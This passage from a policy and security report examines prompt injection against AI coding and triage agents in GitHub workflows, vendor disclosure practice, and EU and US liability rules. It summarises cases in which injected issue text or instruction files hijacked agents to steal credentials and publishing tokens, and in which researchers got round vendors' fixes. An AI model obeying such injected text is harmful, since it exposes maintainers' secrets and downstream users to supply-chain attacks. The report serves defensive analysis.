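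In their list of responses, the researchers marked 21 of the "accepted or fixed" cases as fixed and the other three as accepted, with no repair recorded. Confirmed repairs therefore account for 21 of the 187 priority cases, or 11%. The true figure may be higher, because some maintainers may have repaired their workflows without replying, or after the researchers finished writing. Some of the projects may also have been abandoned.

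The other two responses, from OpenAI about its issue labeler for Codex and from Google about its example workflow for run-gemini-cli, only acknowledged the problem. Google later fixed its workflow, according to the same paper. Small projects often did better. Fifteen of the 26 cases were in repositories with fewer than 400 stars, and maintainers had fixed 14 of those 15. This shows that a lack of staff need not prevent a repair once a report reaches someone. However, the figures cover only projects that answered, so they don't show that small projects are generally more responsive.

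Other people had already reported the flaws in another 153 of the 496 exploitable workflows, but maintainers had not fixed them. Better detection would have revealed nothing new about these workflows, which made up nearly a third of the total. The figure doesn't show how often maintainers fail to fix reported flaws, because workflows repaired after earlier reports would no longer appear in the survey.

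Maintainers also have more reports to read. The OpenInfra Foundation counted 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The newsletter also describes Akrites, a Linux Foundation project whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akrites plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains. That could help widely used libraries, but a hobby project with a dozen stars and an exposed triage agent is unlikely to qualify.

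### How vendors responded

AI vendors have security staff and pay rewards for reports. They often repaired flaws quickly but warned users less consistently. The table includes the three vendors' responses to the attacks that Guan (2026) described in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. "Not stated" means that the published accounts of the finding don't include this information, so an advisory may still exist.

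| Finding | Vendor | Time to repair | What changed | CVE or advisory | How users could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daelman's PromptPwnd | Google | Within four days | Google's own triage workflow | No specific CVE | Aikido's article |
| Comment and Control | Anthropic | About a month, from October to November 2025 | One command blocked, and documentation | Neither | Documentation, then Guan's article in April 2026 |
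| Comment and Control | Google | Not stated | Not stated | Neither | Guan's article |
| Comment and Control | GitHub | No repair reported when it closed the case in March 2026 | No change reported | Neither | Guan's article |
| Wiz's caller-check flaws | OpenAI | Not stated | Code | Not stated | Wiz's article |
| Wiz's caller-check flaws | Anthropic | Not stated | Documentation only | Not stated | Documentation and Wiz's article |
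| RyotaK's claude-code-action flaws | Anthropic | Four days for the caller check, with further repairs until April 2026 | Code | No CVE mentioned | RyotaK's article in June 2026 |
| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack | OpenAI | No repair reported | No change reported | Not stated | NVIDIA's article |
| Novee's Codex flaw | OpenAI | Fixed by August 2026 | Code | Unclear | Black Hat talk and press coverage |

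In most rows, users depended on the researcher to publish the flaw. This mattered in the case of PromptPwnd. The flaw was in a workflow in Google's own repository, so people who used Gemini CLI had nothing to update, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* notes that no specific CVE covers the problem. But Daelman found the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies, which Google's repair did not protect.

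Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, also concludes from Novee's research that organisations with automation like the vendors' could face similar risks.

In response to the same report from Wiz, OpenAI changed its code, while Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a maintainer permits don't need write access. This helps maintainers who are about to set up the action, but those who have already set it up have little reason to read the page again.

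Anthropic did much more in response to RyotaK's report. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Later repairs included removing credentials from the environment of commands that Claude runs. RyotaK found ways around several of these later repairs between February and April. He published his account on 1 June, about four and a half months after the first repair. Waiting was reasonable while other routes of attack were still open, but during that time maintainers had no detailed public account to act on.

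The rewards didn't match the severity ratings. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a finding it rated 9.4 out of 10, and paid RyotaK $4,800, including a bonus, for findings it rated 7.8. RyotaK argues that researchers still have too little incentive to examine this kind of software.

### When the vendor says the product works as designed

Guan's finding about Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review led to the clearest disagreement. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now recommends using it only on trusted pull requests and requiring a maintainer's approval before it runs for outside contributors. On this view, a maintainer who lets strangers' pull requests reach the action is misusing it. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, so his attack needs a workflow that makes those secrets available.

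GitHub initially rejected the Copilot report for a different reason. It described the exposure of credentials as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce and that posed no significant risk. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, including the list of credentials that GitHub had tried to filter out, and argued that GitHub had built the filter to prevent exactly this theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500, but still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

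OpenAI has the best case for not treating a report as a new vulnerability, because the attack NVIDIA reported needed a malicious library that could already run code. NVIDIA accepts this, but argues that a library that can redirect the agent is a new kind of supply-chain risk.

Guan writes that prompt injection isn't a bug in these attacks, because the agent has to read titles and comments to do its job, and he doesn't claim that vendors can simply patch it. He complains that they didn't warn people. "If they don't publish an advisory, those users may never know they are vulnerable," he told Lyons, adding that he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions.

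The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* suggests that vendors have no established way to disclose these flaws because they arise from a model's behaviour and the available defences are only partial. This explanation has some merit, since an advisory usually names a version that solves the problem, and no version of a model reliably resists every injection. If vendors issued a CVE for each wording that worked as an injection, maintainers would soon ignore the alerts.

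Vendors also leave ordinary programming errors without CVEs. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat presentation on coding agents, counts seven command injections, in which an attacker slips a command past a program's checks. The researchers had reported four in Claude Code, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. Only two of the seven had CVEs, both for Claude Code. Some CVEs may have been pending, but uncertainty about how to classify a model's behaviour can't explain why the other five had none.

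CVEs for flaws that involve prompt injection already exist. Wiz points to several for Claude Code whose descriptions state that an attacker needs to get untrusted text into the model's context. The attacker uses that text to exploit a flaw in the program. Wang and colleagues' reports led to CVEs for two projects' own workflows: nnUNet's issue triage and a general Claude workflow in InternLM's xtuner. Seven more CVEs were pending.

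One workable rule is that a finding qualifies if a safeguard that the vendor built or documented has failed. RyotaK's finding clearly qualifies, because Anthropic had promised in its documentation that outside bots couldn't start the action. The Copilot finding also qualifies, because GitHub's filter left the credentials accessible. NVIDIA's finding does not, because OpenAI had not promised that Codex would be safe in a build that runs hostile code.

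The case for an advisory is less clear for Claude Code Security Review, because no safeguard failed if Anthropic never promised protection against injection. But the action exists to review pull requests for security flaws, and projects have the most reason to want that review for strangers' code. Anthropic also rated the finding critical and changed the action in response. A vendor that does both should publish an advisory, even if the only advice is to stop using the action on untrusted pull requests.

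The rule doesn't help researchers whose findings fall outside a vendor's reporting programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a technique for getting a coding agent to treat malicious code as safe to run. The researchers said their report was outside the scope of the companies' disclosure policies. A vendor can reasonably decline to pay for such reports, but it should still give researchers a private place to send them.

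### Why a repair may not reach the projects that need it

A workflow can refer to an action by a major version, such as v1, which the author moves forward with each release. It can also name one exact version or commit, which is called pinning. Projects that follow v1 receive repairs automatically, while pinned projects keep the old code until someone changes the workflow file.

Pinning still improves security. If an attacker had used RyotaK's method to alter claude-code-action, projects that followed v1 could have run the malicious version immediately, while pinned projects would have been safe. Maintainers can keep most of this protection by pinning each action to a commit and having Dependabot propose updates for a person to review. They also need advisories to know which updates are urgent.

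One update may not cover every flaw. *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a post on the personal blog trackr.live, points out that Anthropic repaired two separate programs. It lists Claude Code 2.1.128 as the fix for the file-reading flaw that Microsoft found, whereas RyotaK's flaws required a new version of the action. A maintainer should check the version numbers of both Claude Code and the action.

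Updating the action does not change a maintainer's own settings. After RyotaK reported that the action's public run summaries could leak credentials, Anthropic turned the summaries off by default. But a workflow that lets every account start the agent still does so after the update, and the agent may have other ways to publish what it reads. RyotaK therefore advises maintainers to update the action and also search their workflows for the setting that lets every account start the agent.

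Anthropic's block on the command that Guan used has a similar limit. The command lists running programs and their environment variables, and Guan notes that another common command can read the same information. He therefore prefers a list of permitted tools to a list of blocked ones.

Copied workflows are the hardest to reach because each project owns its copy of the flawed file. Seven of the 26 responses that Wang and colleagues received concerned a file with the same name as GitHub's `summary.yml` template. Six of those maintainers had repaired their copies, and the seventh had accepted the report. CVEs were pending for three of the seven, so one mistake in a template could get several identifiers, each for a different project that copied it.

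An action author can reach some of the projects that copied a faulty example by publishing a new release that won't run with dangerous settings and prints the reason in the log. This wouldn't help projects pinned to an older version or catch an unsafe script that runs after the action finishes. For those cases, the author could search GitHub for copies of the example and privately notify each project that has a private channel.

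## What laws, licences and vendors' terms already assign

Since September 2026, European Union law has required manufacturers to tell the authorities and affected users when attackers are exploiting a flaw in an agent or action. Before then, vendors could largely decide whether to tell users. A second EU law, on compensation for defective products, covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Neither law applies to most unpaid maintainers, so some victims of a hijacked agent will have nobody to claim compensation from.

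### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer is a person or company that develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The product can be free if the manufacturer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act has no exemption for small companies or companies outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* (2026).

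An open-source software steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives long-term support to free software intended for commercial use. An individual can't be a steward. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers.

Most volunteers are neither. The European Commission adopted guidance on this in July 2026, which the law firm Orrick summarises in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under the guidance, responsibility for a free project lies with whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. People who only contribute code are not responsible.

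| Situation | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
| An individual publishes a free library with a donation link | None |
| A foundation supports a free library that companies build into their products | Steward |
| A company charges for its open-source software | Manufacturer |
| A company sells one edition and gives away another | Manufacturer of the paid edition, steward of the free one |
| A company gives away software that earns money through its other products or services | Manufacturer |

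Some of these answers depend on guidance that is not legally binding. The Act's preamble lists donations above a project's costs, and support priced above cost, as possible signs of commercial activity. The guidance is more lenient on both points, so the question is not settled for a volunteer who earns a living from support contracts.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their actions for free, but each action normally sends paid requests to its company's own model. This resembles the last row of the table, so each company is probably the manufacturer of its action. This is uncertain because the Act covers software that users run on their own side, and an action usually runs on GitHub's machines. The case is stronger for the command-line programs inside the actions, since developers also install those on their own computers. The Act can also cover a model accessed over the internet as remote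 processing if the company's installed program needs it to work, though the model is not a product by itself.

As a platform, GitHub has few duties under the Act. Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market, and a separate directive covers cloud services. For the actions it publishes, GitHub is in much the same position as other action authors.

The Commission's guidance also excludes a manufacturer's internal build and release systems from the remote processing that counts as part of a product, so the Act sets no specific standard for an agent workflow. But a manufacturer has to take its risk assessment into account when it develops, produces and delivers the product. A company whose triage agent could reach its release job would therefore have good reason to cover both in that assessment.

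### What manufacturers must report now

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect product security, including for products that were already on the market. The European Commission's page on reporting under the Act gives the deadlines.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
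| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

Manufacturers send these reports through one online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, explain how to limit the damage.

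An injection in a company's repository is more likely to count as a severe incident than as an exploited vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product, and the workflow that triages issues isn't part of what users install. But an incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel for security updates. By the same reasoning, a company that learns its publishing token was stolen should report the theft even if nobody has used it.

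The deadlines start when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. An unconfirmed message from someone who claims to hold a company's credentials might not start them by itself, but the company would have to investigate it quickly.

The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has a large gap for action authors. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers discovered most of the published flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Under these rules, a vendor that received the same findings today could fix the flaws without reporting them or warning anyone. The gap should narrow in December 2027, when manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed.

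Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's article on fines also applies only from December 2027. Even then, the smallest companies will face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and stewards will face no fines at all.

### What changes in December 2027

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design their products securely, ship them with secure default settings, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products already on the market will be exempt from these requirements until someone substantially modifies them, which may happen soon for software under active development.

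If an action is a product under the Act, the requirement for secure defaults would make it hard for its author to defend a default that lets any account start an agent able to push code. A warning in the documentation might not be enough, because the Act covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Anthropic, for example, recommends its security review action only for trusted pull requests, but it is easy to foresee that maintainers will want to use it on strangers' code.

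Manufacturers will also have to check the third-party components they build into their products, including free libraries whose authors have no duties under the Act. According to the Act's preamble, they could do this by reviewing a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases or running additional security tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must tell the maintainer, deal with it in its own product and share any fix it develops. Volunteer maintainers could therefore receive useful fixes, but also more reports to read.

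These checks would often miss an exposed agent workflow, because the library's code may be sound and many workflow flaws never appear in a vulnerability database. To find the problem, a company would have to read or scan the library's workflow files. The duty also covers only components that become part of the product, so it wouldn't normally cover an action that runs only in the repository.

Stewards will need a documented cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities. According to Mondaq, their limited reporting duties also start in December 2027. They will have to report severe incidents that affect systems they provide for developing the software. A foundation's own build server clearly counts as such a system, but it is less clear whether a repository the foundation keeps on GitHub does.

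### Who can claim compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act is enforced mainly by public authorities and does not itself compensate victims. Victims can seek compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Earlier products remain under the old rules.

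A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. If a defect contributed to the damage, the fact that an attacker exploited it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

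Under the directive, software counts as a product even when people use it only over the internet. The preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers and that source code alone is not a product. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

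Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to other property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted personal files | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Destroyed or corrupted files used for work | No |
| A stolen password or leaked private code | No, since a leak doesn't count as destruction or corruption |
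| Lost sales and the cost of replacing credentials | No |

Developers are the people most likely to install a compromised library, but the rule on work files leaves many of their losses uncovered. The Commission's original proposal excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). The final directive also excludes files used for both work and private life. Many attacks on agent workflows aim to steal credentials, so the direct victims of a successful theft would often get no compensation.

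A victim could also try to claim from the developer of the model that followed the injection. They would mainly dispute whether the model's susceptibility is a defect. The developer could reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete resistance to injection, because no current model provides it. But it would struggle to argue that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited to reveal the defect, since developers have known about prompt injection for years. A claim against an action author for a broken caller check would be simpler, because a working check was clearly possible.

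Claimants may also have trouble obtaining evidence, since the runner disappears after the job and the vendor holds many of the records. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

These rights depend on national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. Reed Smith found in late summer that most were far from finished.

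| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

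Of the countries with draft laws, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along and aimed to adopt theirs in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The national laws will also differ in places. Finland, for example, excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects.

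### What licences and vendors' terms can and can't remove

Open-source licences usually place the risk on the user. The widely used MIT licence provides the software "as is" and rules out the author's liability for any claim or damages. The Apache 2.0 licence has similar disclaimers and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their use, but it makes an exception for liability that the law may impose anyway, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

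Vendors' terms make customers responsible for how they use a model's output. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms required customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's terms for individuals required users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, and Google's terms for the Gemini API made developers responsible for their use of generated content. GitHub's terms of service offered the platform "as is". Vendors revise these terms often, so maintainers should check the version that applies to their account.

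These clauses are mainly about bad answers, but they could also help a vendor when a hijacked agent makes a harmful change. Vendors' technical documentation also leaves maintainers responsible for configuring the tools safely, as in Anthropic's warning about its security review action and GitHub's warning about badly allocated permissions. A maintainer who ignored such a warning would have a weaker claim against the vendor.

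Vendors' terms can't remove a manufacturer's duties to the authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer also can't use a contract or licence to exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. That person may never have agreed to the vendor's terms anyway, since installing a library doesn't create a contract with the company whose model triaged the library's issues.

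Disclaimers still matter for losses the directive doesn't cover. A business that loses work files would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law, where a disclaimer or a limit on damages may be valid. Companies can also use contracts to decide which of them ultimately pays for a successful claim. Reed Smith advises them to review how their agreements allocate responsibility for security updates and compensation.

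### Law and guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to either EU law. Federal law does prohibit deceptive business practices, including misleading consumers about a company's security. State laws require notice of many leaks of personal data, and stealing credentials is a crime. Victims can sue for negligence or under state product liability law, but courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Licence disclaimers therefore tend to protect American software authors more than European ones.

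Official work on agent security is still guidance. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing agents (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026). In February it launched a programme of standards work on agents (*Announcing the “AI Agent Standards Initiative” for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, 2026). It also sought comments by 2 April on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Identity and authorisation are directly relevant to the caller checks that repositories rely on.

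None of this work creates a duty for maintainers or vendors. The law firm Pillsbury suggests it may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements and checks on suppliers. That guidance could then bind a company through its contracts. A volunteer with no customers would probably face much less pressure.

### Two projects hit by the same injection

Suppose two projects use the same triage agent, and in mid-December 2026 an attacker uses the same injection to get both projects' publishing tokens. The attacker publishes malicious releases that delete files and steal saved passwords. Some victims live in Lithuania, where the new liability law takes effect on 9 December.

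One project is a free library that an unpaid volunteer maintains, with a donation link on its page. The other is an open-source product that a company sells, and the malicious release reaches its paying customers.

| Question | Volunteer's library | Company's product |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Not the volunteer, though they may report voluntarily | The company, starting with an early warning within 24 hours |
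| Can someone claim for lost family photos? | Not from the volunteer under the directive | Possibly, from the company |
| Can a business claim for lost work files? | Not under the directive | Not under the directive, but perhaps under its contract |
| Can anyone claim for a stolen password alone? | Not under the directive | Not under the directive |

Someone who lost photos through the volunteer's library may still have a claim if the library was part of a commercial product. The company that built the library into its product could be liable for the defect, and would have to report the attack if it was a severe incident for that product. Someone who installed the library directly would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. How that law treats an unpaid author with a disclaimer varies by country.

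The claim against the company may also fail. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did not place the product on the market, and here an attacker published the malicious version with a stolen token. The victim could argue that the product they already had was defective because it accepted an update from anyone who held one token. This argument is much stronger for an existing customer who received the release as an update than for someone who installed it for the first time. Courts have not yet decided such a case under the new rules.

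If the release reached only a free edition, the company would normally be a steward of that edition under the guidance, not a manufacturer, and would have no reporting duty until December 2027. But if the free edition earned money by drawing users to another paid service, the company could still be a manufacturer, in which case it would have to report now. A company in this position should report anyway, because notification alone does not increase its liability under the Act.

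Neither EU law covers the projects' own losses, such as the bill for model usage and the hours spent replacing credentials and checking old releases. The attacker owes compensation in principle, but victims may never learn who the attacker was. The company might recover some of its costs from insurance, but the volunteer would probably have to bear their own losses of money and time.

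## Who should carry the duty: the arguments tested

The law will often leave the victims of a hijacked agent without compensation, which makes preventing the attack more important. The attacker is most to blame but may never be found. The maintainer, the action author, the platform, the model developer and the companies that use the project's software could each have prevented the harm, but each can plausibly blame someone else.

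### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi helped found the economic study of accident law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that efficient rules minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. For accidents and pollution, this suggests that whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply should bear it. Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider", though later writers often say "least-cost avoider".

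Ordinary negligence law requires a harder calculation. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, summarise the formula of the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Nobody can yet estimate P for a triage agent, because it depends on who attacks, how often they try and how the model reacts to their wording.

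In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an article on strict liability, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) propose that courts leave this calculation to others and decide only which party was best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. They acknowledge that one party may be better placed to compare the costs and another to act, in which case the court has to weigh their advantages. This split is common in repositories. For example, a maintainer knows how much damage a stolen publishing token could do, but only GitHub can change how its cache works.

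*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests judging each party by what it knows about an agent, how far it can alter the agent, and what resources it has. It warns against making blame the main criterion, because companies could then excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Together, these works suggest five tests.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | Can this party change the part that failed? |
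| Knowledge | Does it know, or could it easily find out, that the part is dangerous? |
| Cost of prevention | Can it add the safeguard more cheaply than anyone else? |
| Ability to bear the loss | Could it pay for the harm, or spread the cost among many customers? |
| Incentives | Would giving it the duty lead to more prevention? |

The tests can conflict. A volunteer may be able to prevent a theft in five minutes but unable to pay for any of the damage. Calabresi and Melamed accept that efficiency is only one reason for a legal rule, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. It therefore helps to separate the duty to take a precaution from the duty to pay when it fails.

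### Maintainers know the project but not the product

Maintainers have the most direct control, and often nobody else knows whether a token can publish an update to millions of people or only a test version. Vendors rely on this argument when their terms and documentation make customers responsible for safe configuration.

Maintainers know much less about the agent itself. They had no reason to suspect that Claude Code's file-reading tool could reach the model key. They can also be wrong about their own secrets, as Cline was when it relied on an approval step to protect its production releases.

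Maintainers also make the final choices before a workflow runs, and the legal doctrine of last clear chance places responsibility on whoever had the last opportunity to avoid an accident. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) finds that this doctrine generally fails to produce the best level of care when either of two parties could prevent an accident.

Calabresi and Hirschoff give an example of how a similar rule can cause waste. An injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If victims who could have protected themselves get no compensation, the injurer may save the $5 and rely on the victim to act. Preventing the accident then costs $45 more than necessary. An action author who leaves caller checks to maintainers causes the same kind of waste, because each project's maintainers then have to do work that would have taken the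 author less effort.

Maintainers should decide whether the public may start the agent, which credentials and tools it gets, and what its output is allowed to change. These decisions depend on the project, so a vendor can't make them well without knowing it.

### Action authors choose once for thousands of projects

Wang and colleagues argue that action authors should build in caller checks because relying on workflow authors to add them is "fragile". In their survey, built-in checks protected about six times as many workflows as maintainers' own checks. They also want action authors to keep trusted instructions separate from strangers' text and, where possible, restrict answers to formats such as a validated set of labels.

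Avoiding duplicated work is a strong argument for this position. The survey found 244 workflows that use Google's run-gemini-cli, which had no caller check. Google could write one check for all of them. If each maintainer instead needed half an hour to write and test one, the work would take 122 hours in total, and some of the checks would probably be wrong.

A closed default also makes mistakes easier to notice. If a maintainer wants the public to start the agent but forgets to allow it, the agent doesn't respond to newcomers and someone soon complains. If the default is open and the maintainer wrongly assumes it is closed, everything seems to work until an attack.

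Maintainers can switch off a strict default, as Cline's did. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer may, within limits, escape liability when a user intentionally circumvents robust and reasonable safeguards. That defence would suit a developer whose action someone rewrote to remove its caller check. It is less convincing when the action's author provides a setting that turns the check off, because the author can foresee that people will use it.

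The author can also make that setting harder to choose, as GitHub did by putting "unsafe" in the name of a checkout option, and can limit the damage when someone chooses it anyway. When a maintainer admits accounts without write access, claude-code-action already runs shell commands in a sandbox, and it could also deny the agent an unrestricted shell.

A vendor can fairly object that it can't see whether a triage job shares a cache with a release job, and it should not have a duty to prevent a danger it has no practical way to detect. But an action can read its own settings, and Cline's settings were dangerous even without the shared cache, because they let any account start an agent with an unrestricted shell. The action could have warned about that combination without any information about Cline's releases.

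Large vendors can also bear losses. Pardolesi and Tassone describe Calabresi's argument that manufacturers can raise prices slightly to cover accidents, which in effect insures their customers. Someone who publishes an action for free can't do this. The action grll/claude-code-action, published from an account other than Anthropic's, appears in 125 workflows in the survey and has no caller check. If its publisher is a volunteer, they can still add the check more easily than anyone else, but they are a poor source of compensation.

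### GitHub controls what the jobs share

GitHub sets the rules for tokens, triggers and caches. It also stores all of a repository's workflow files, so it could detect when a repository has both triage and release jobs, which an action author can't see.

GitHub already applies strict rules to the agents it hosts. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, explains that only people with write access can assign the Copilot coding agent to an issue, and that the agent reads issue comments only from people with that access. GitHub does not automatically give the agent the project's workflow secrets. The agent can open pull requests but can't commit directly to the default branch, and a person has to start the project's tests on its pull requests. Another company's agent in an ordinary workflow gets few of these protections unless the action author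 or maintainer adds them.

These rules are evidence that GitHub considers such limits practical, at least for an agent that writes code. They are weaker evidence that the limits are sufficient, since Guan reported getting past other protections on a Copilot agent. The rules would also be too strict for a triage agent meant to answer newcomers.

The main objection to giving GitHub more duties is that it doesn't know what each project intends, so a rule that protects one project may break another. GitHub could reduce this risk by introducing separate caches with the same precautions as its default block on `pull_request_target`, a trial period and a way to opt out, and by starting with jobs that strangers can trigger. GitHub already designs its Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an attacker may take over a component and misuse all its privileges, but the cache in ordinary workflows offers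 little protection if that happens.

GitHub is also a good fallback when another party does nothing. If it isn't clear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would assign it to whoever can most easily get the right party to act. A library's users would have to spend a lot to negotiate with every maintainer and action author they depend on, whereas GitHub can reach all of them by changing a default. But GitHub competes with some of these action authors, so it should apply any new restriction equally to its own agents.

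### Model developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it

Only model developers can train models never to follow a stranger's instructions, and many of the other safeguards would matter less if they succeeded. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find AI developers to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or when the developer knows more about it than they do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars, including Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero, who argue that companies could be liable for design defects in their AI products. Having to pay for harm would then encourage them to design safer products.

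These arguments support placing the duty on whoever designs the whole agent more than on whoever trains the model. The economic studies compare developers with operators, but a repository agent also has an action author, who decides which tools the model can use. The maintainer also knows what the project's credentials can do, which the developer doesn't. When one company supplies both the model and the action, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, it has no good reason to blame one for a failure of the other.

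Developers can't yet promise complete resistance. Endor Labs' *Prompt Injection Against Coding Agents* (2026) cites a research synthesis in which attacks adapted to their target beat the best defences more than 85% of the time. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells controls for coding agents. It also doesn't say how many tries each attack had, so the figure isn't comparable with the Gray Swan competition's rates per attempt, but both sets of results indicate that resistance is still incomplete.

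If model developers had to guarantee that a model never obeys a stranger, they could not offer any current model for this work. It would be fairer to require them to keep reducing the failure rate, test their models inside real actions and publish the results. They should report attacks through instruction files separately from attacks through issue text, because several models that resisted one were vulnerable to the other. Action authors and maintainers could then decide how much to rely on the model.

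### Companies that profit from free software

A company may earn a great deal from a library that a volunteer maintains, and it can usually bear losses that the volunteer can't, so it seems fair for the company to pay for some of the library's security.

Profit alone is a weak reason for legal liability. *Agents of Chaos* explains that under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a court can make a company give up profits it gained unjustly at others' expense, and it cites scholars who apply the doctrine to AI developers. But a company that uses a free library as the licence allows has not obviously done anything unjust.

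Profit is a better reason to contribute. The licence lets the company use the code but doesn't entitle it to free security work. A company that contributes nothing has little right to complain if a volunteer takes a week to answer its report.

Companies that depend on a project can't edit its workflows, but they can control what they install. The unauthorised Cline release was the current version for less than eight hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided it. That wait would also delay security fixes by a day unless someone made an exception for them.

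Getting companies to fund prevention is harder. Calabresi and Melamed describe a freeloader who wants a public park but won't contribute because others will probably pay enough. Suppose a $2,000 review of a library's workflows reduces the expected losses of 100 companies by $100 each. Together the companies would save $10,000, but none would gain by paying for the review alone. A foundation that collects money from many companies could solve this problem, and Akrites may do so for some critical packages.

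### When "shared responsibility" leaves a gap

Wiz set out to map the "shared responsibility model" for AI actions. The phrase comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures the buildings, machines and network, and customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. For example, customers usually update the operating system on a virtual machine they rent, while the provider does this for a managed database. The phrase is useful when the provider publishes who is responsible for what in each service.

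Wiz doesn't define the phrase, but it gives separate recommendations to workflow authors and action authors. For caller checks, the action author should supply a closed default, and the maintainer should avoid the settings that open it. Both steps are needed because a check has no effect once someone turns it off.

Neither set of recommendations mentions the shared cache, and Wiz lists no duties for the platform or the model developer. Either GitHub or Cline alone could have blocked the Cline attack's route through the cache, so each could assume that the other would act.

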